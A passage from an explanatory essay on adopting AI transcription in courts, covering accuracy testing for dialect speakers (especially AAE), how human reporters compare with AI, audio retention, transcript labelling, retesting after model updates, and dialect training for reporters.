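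A further study will examine whether Justice Transcribe can produce Crown Court transcripts, which contractors now make by hand. The contract requires 99.5% accuracy, according to Slator's *UK Confirms Trial of AI Transcription in Courts and Doctors Surgeries*, but an average can hide many errors in one person's speech. Suppose a witness with an unfamiliar accent speaks only 5% of the words in a trial but gives what may be the most important testimony. If the transcriber gets 5% of the witness's words wrong and 0.25% of everyone else's, the overall error rate is about 0.49%, so the transcript passes.

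Lawyers have asked how the government will verify accuracy. Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, told the New Law Journal that faster and cheaper transcripts would benefit everyone involved if they are accurate. The legal status of AI transcripts also needs settling. In January 2026, the justice minister answered a parliamentary question about whether they would have the same evidential status as human transcripts in appeals. Her answer, *Criminal Proceedings* (Sackman, 2026), described pilots in which AI assists judges. A court shouldn't treat AI transcripts as equal to certified ones until it has tested their accuracy for the people who appear before it.

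### What people and software each offer

Human reporters can ask a witness to repeat something, which software working from a recording after the hearing can't do. An error rate doesn't capture this advantage. When Jeantel said "second later" at the Zimmerman trial, the reporter asked about it, and she answered "a couple second later".

Reporters ask speakers to repeat themselves only when they know they have missed something. The reporter who wrote "Ben" for "been" had no reason to stop the speaker. Some Philadelphia reporters also felt discouraged from interrupting, and repeated interruptions could make a witness seem incoherent to the jury. A member of staff could watch live AI text and ask for repeats, but they would face the same limits, and the Californian reporters complained that court staff are busy with other duties.

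The other advantage is accountability. A named reporter certifies the transcript and can lose their certification for misconduct. If a court uses AI, it needs to name someone to take the same responsibility. That person should listen to the recording, but listening to the whole hearing would take up much of the time that AI saves.

In a paper on the risks of AI transcription, NCRA, the court reporters' association, warns that without a proper record, an appeal court may have to rely on the best available means, including the appellant's memory. The warning is sound, although NCRA has a clear interest in protecting its members' jobs. It is also a good argument for using AI in places like California, where the alternative is often no record at all.

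| Record | Main benefit | Main danger for dialect speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter, no audio | Can ask for repeats | Nobody can check a misheard word later |
| Reporter and audio | Can ask for repeats, and others can check | Someone has to notice the error |
| AI transcript and audio | Available when there is no reporter | Readers may trust the text and never listen |
| AI transcript, no audio | Cheap to store and search | Errors are permanent |
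| No record | No false quotations | Most appeals fail |

A reporter with audio is usually the best choice where a court can get both. An AI transcript with audio is clearly better than no record, but without audio it could be worse than none for someone it misquotes, especially if the court presumes it is correct. With no transcript, a California appellant can at least ask for a "settled statement", a summary of the hearing that the parties and the judge work out together. Guerrero calls this process cumbersome and no substitute for a verbatim record, but the appellant doesn't have to start by disproving a false quotation.

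### Deciding whether to use an AI transcript

A court or agency should first write down what people will use the transcripts for, because the same system may be good enough for one purpose and dangerous for another.

| Use | Suitable role for AI text |
|---|---|
| Finding a passage in a recording | Use it unchecked, linked to the audio |
| Notes of a meeting or hearing | Use it as a draft that someone who was present corrects |
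| Quoting a person as evidence | Quote only after someone who knows the dialect has checked the audio |
| Official transcript | Certify only after a qualified person has checked the whole recording |

People tend to find new uses for records. A probation officer's notes may start as a reminder and later become evidence about what someone admitted. The rule for quoting should therefore apply whenever anyone takes words from the notes for a formal decision.

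The next step is to set a limit on meaning-changing errors that the system must meet for every group, perhaps 1% of utterances for an official transcript. An evaluator should compare this limit with the highest error rate consistent with the test results, not the observed rate. Otherwise, a group could pass because too few of its utterances were tested. If coders find no such errors in 50 utterances, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, they would need to find no errors in about 300 utterances, or at most one in about 470. These figures assume that the utterances are independent. If each speaker contributes 20 utterances, the evaluator might need nearly three times as many in total.

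If the system fails for AAE speakers, the court can require someone who knows AAE to check every transcript of that type, or use the AI text only for searching. Either option is simpler than sending only Black speakers' testimony for extra checks, which the court shouldn't do. Not all Black speakers use AAE, and officials would have to classify witnesses by race or by the sound of their voices. The court should also test its human reporters against the same limit, because replacing the AI with reporters who also fail won't fix the problem.

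A court should keep the audio at least until every deadline for an appeal or complaint has passed, and treat it as authoritative if anyone disputes the transcript. Recordings of closed hearings or abuse cases raise serious privacy concerns, so the court should restrict access to them. Deleting them early would protect privacy, but would leave misquoted speakers with no proof of what they said. When jurors ask to hear testimony again, playing the recording avoids the transcriber's mistakes, although some jurors may still misunderstand the speaker.

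Every AI transcript needs a label that gives the system, its version and the date. The label should also state whether the reviewer listened to all, part or none of the recording, because "reviewed by a person" could mean that someone only read the text. Anyone who copies a passage into another document should include the label.

Speakers need a practical way to correct the text. The federal rules for civil cases give deposition witnesses who ask in time 30 days to review the transcript or recording and list any changes, with their reasons. A court could offer something similar for AI transcripts, with free access to the audio and help for people who have no lawyer. Some speakers will try to change what they said instead of how the system wrote it down, so the court can keep the original and corrected transcripts and have someone who knows the dialect compare them with the recording.

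Finally, the court should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, since a new version can be better on average but worse for one accent. The court should keep a private set of test recordings with adjudicated references, and the contract should prevent the supplier from updating the system without notice. If a new version fails for any group, the court can keep using the old one. The stored audio also lets the court correct important transcripts when it discovers that an earlier version had a systematic fault.

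### Dialect tests, training and interpreters

These safeguards depend on people who understand the dialect, and there may not be enough of them. Alger proposes mandatory training and competency tests in nonstandard dialects for court reporters, training on language bias, and AAE interpreters, though each of these has drawbacks.

A dialect test would close the most obvious gap in certification. But none of the reporters in the Philadelphia experiment would have passed at 95%, so strictly enforcing that mark would leave courts that already lack reporters with even fewer. States would also have to decide which dialects to test. A better first step would be to report a separate dialect score without making it a condition of the job. Courts could then use the scores to assign reporters to suitable cases and see who needs help, and states could set a pass mark once training had produced enough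 qualified reporters.

Training reporters in the dialect is sensible, but there is little evidence yet that it works, so courts should test reporters before and after the training, and again some months later. The case for bias training as a way to improve transcripts is weaker, because the Philadelphia experiment didn't show that reporters' negative views of the speakers caused errors. A reporter with no prejudice against AAE could still fail to recognize stressed "been". Bias training might do more for jurors and judges, who decide whether to believe a witness.

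*Black English for Lawyers* explains that courts don't provide interpreters for AAE because its speakers are fluent in English. Some witnesses might find the offer of an interpreter insulting. An interpreter would also have to choose one meaning when a sentence has two, and the record might then contain the interpreter's choice instead of the witness's words.

Having experts check transcripts against recordings avoids most of these objections. King and Rickford describe a British police interview in which a speaker of Jamaican Creole said "mi drap a groun", meaning "I fell to the ground". The first transcript read "I drop the gun". A Jamaican Creole interpreter compared it with the recording and corrected it. An AAE expert could do the same for disputed or important passages, and put any explanation in a separate note so that the speaker's words stay unchanged.

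Lawyers could catch some errors if they knew more AAE. *Black English for Lawyers* lists words that can sound alike in the dialect, such as "told" and "toad" or "under" and "on the", so lawyers can look for likely mistakes in a transcript. But a lawyer or judge who knows only a little AAE may apply a rule too confidently. The article warns against this because speakers differ and the language keeps changing. It tells lawyers not to settle a meaning by citing a dictionary or the article alone.
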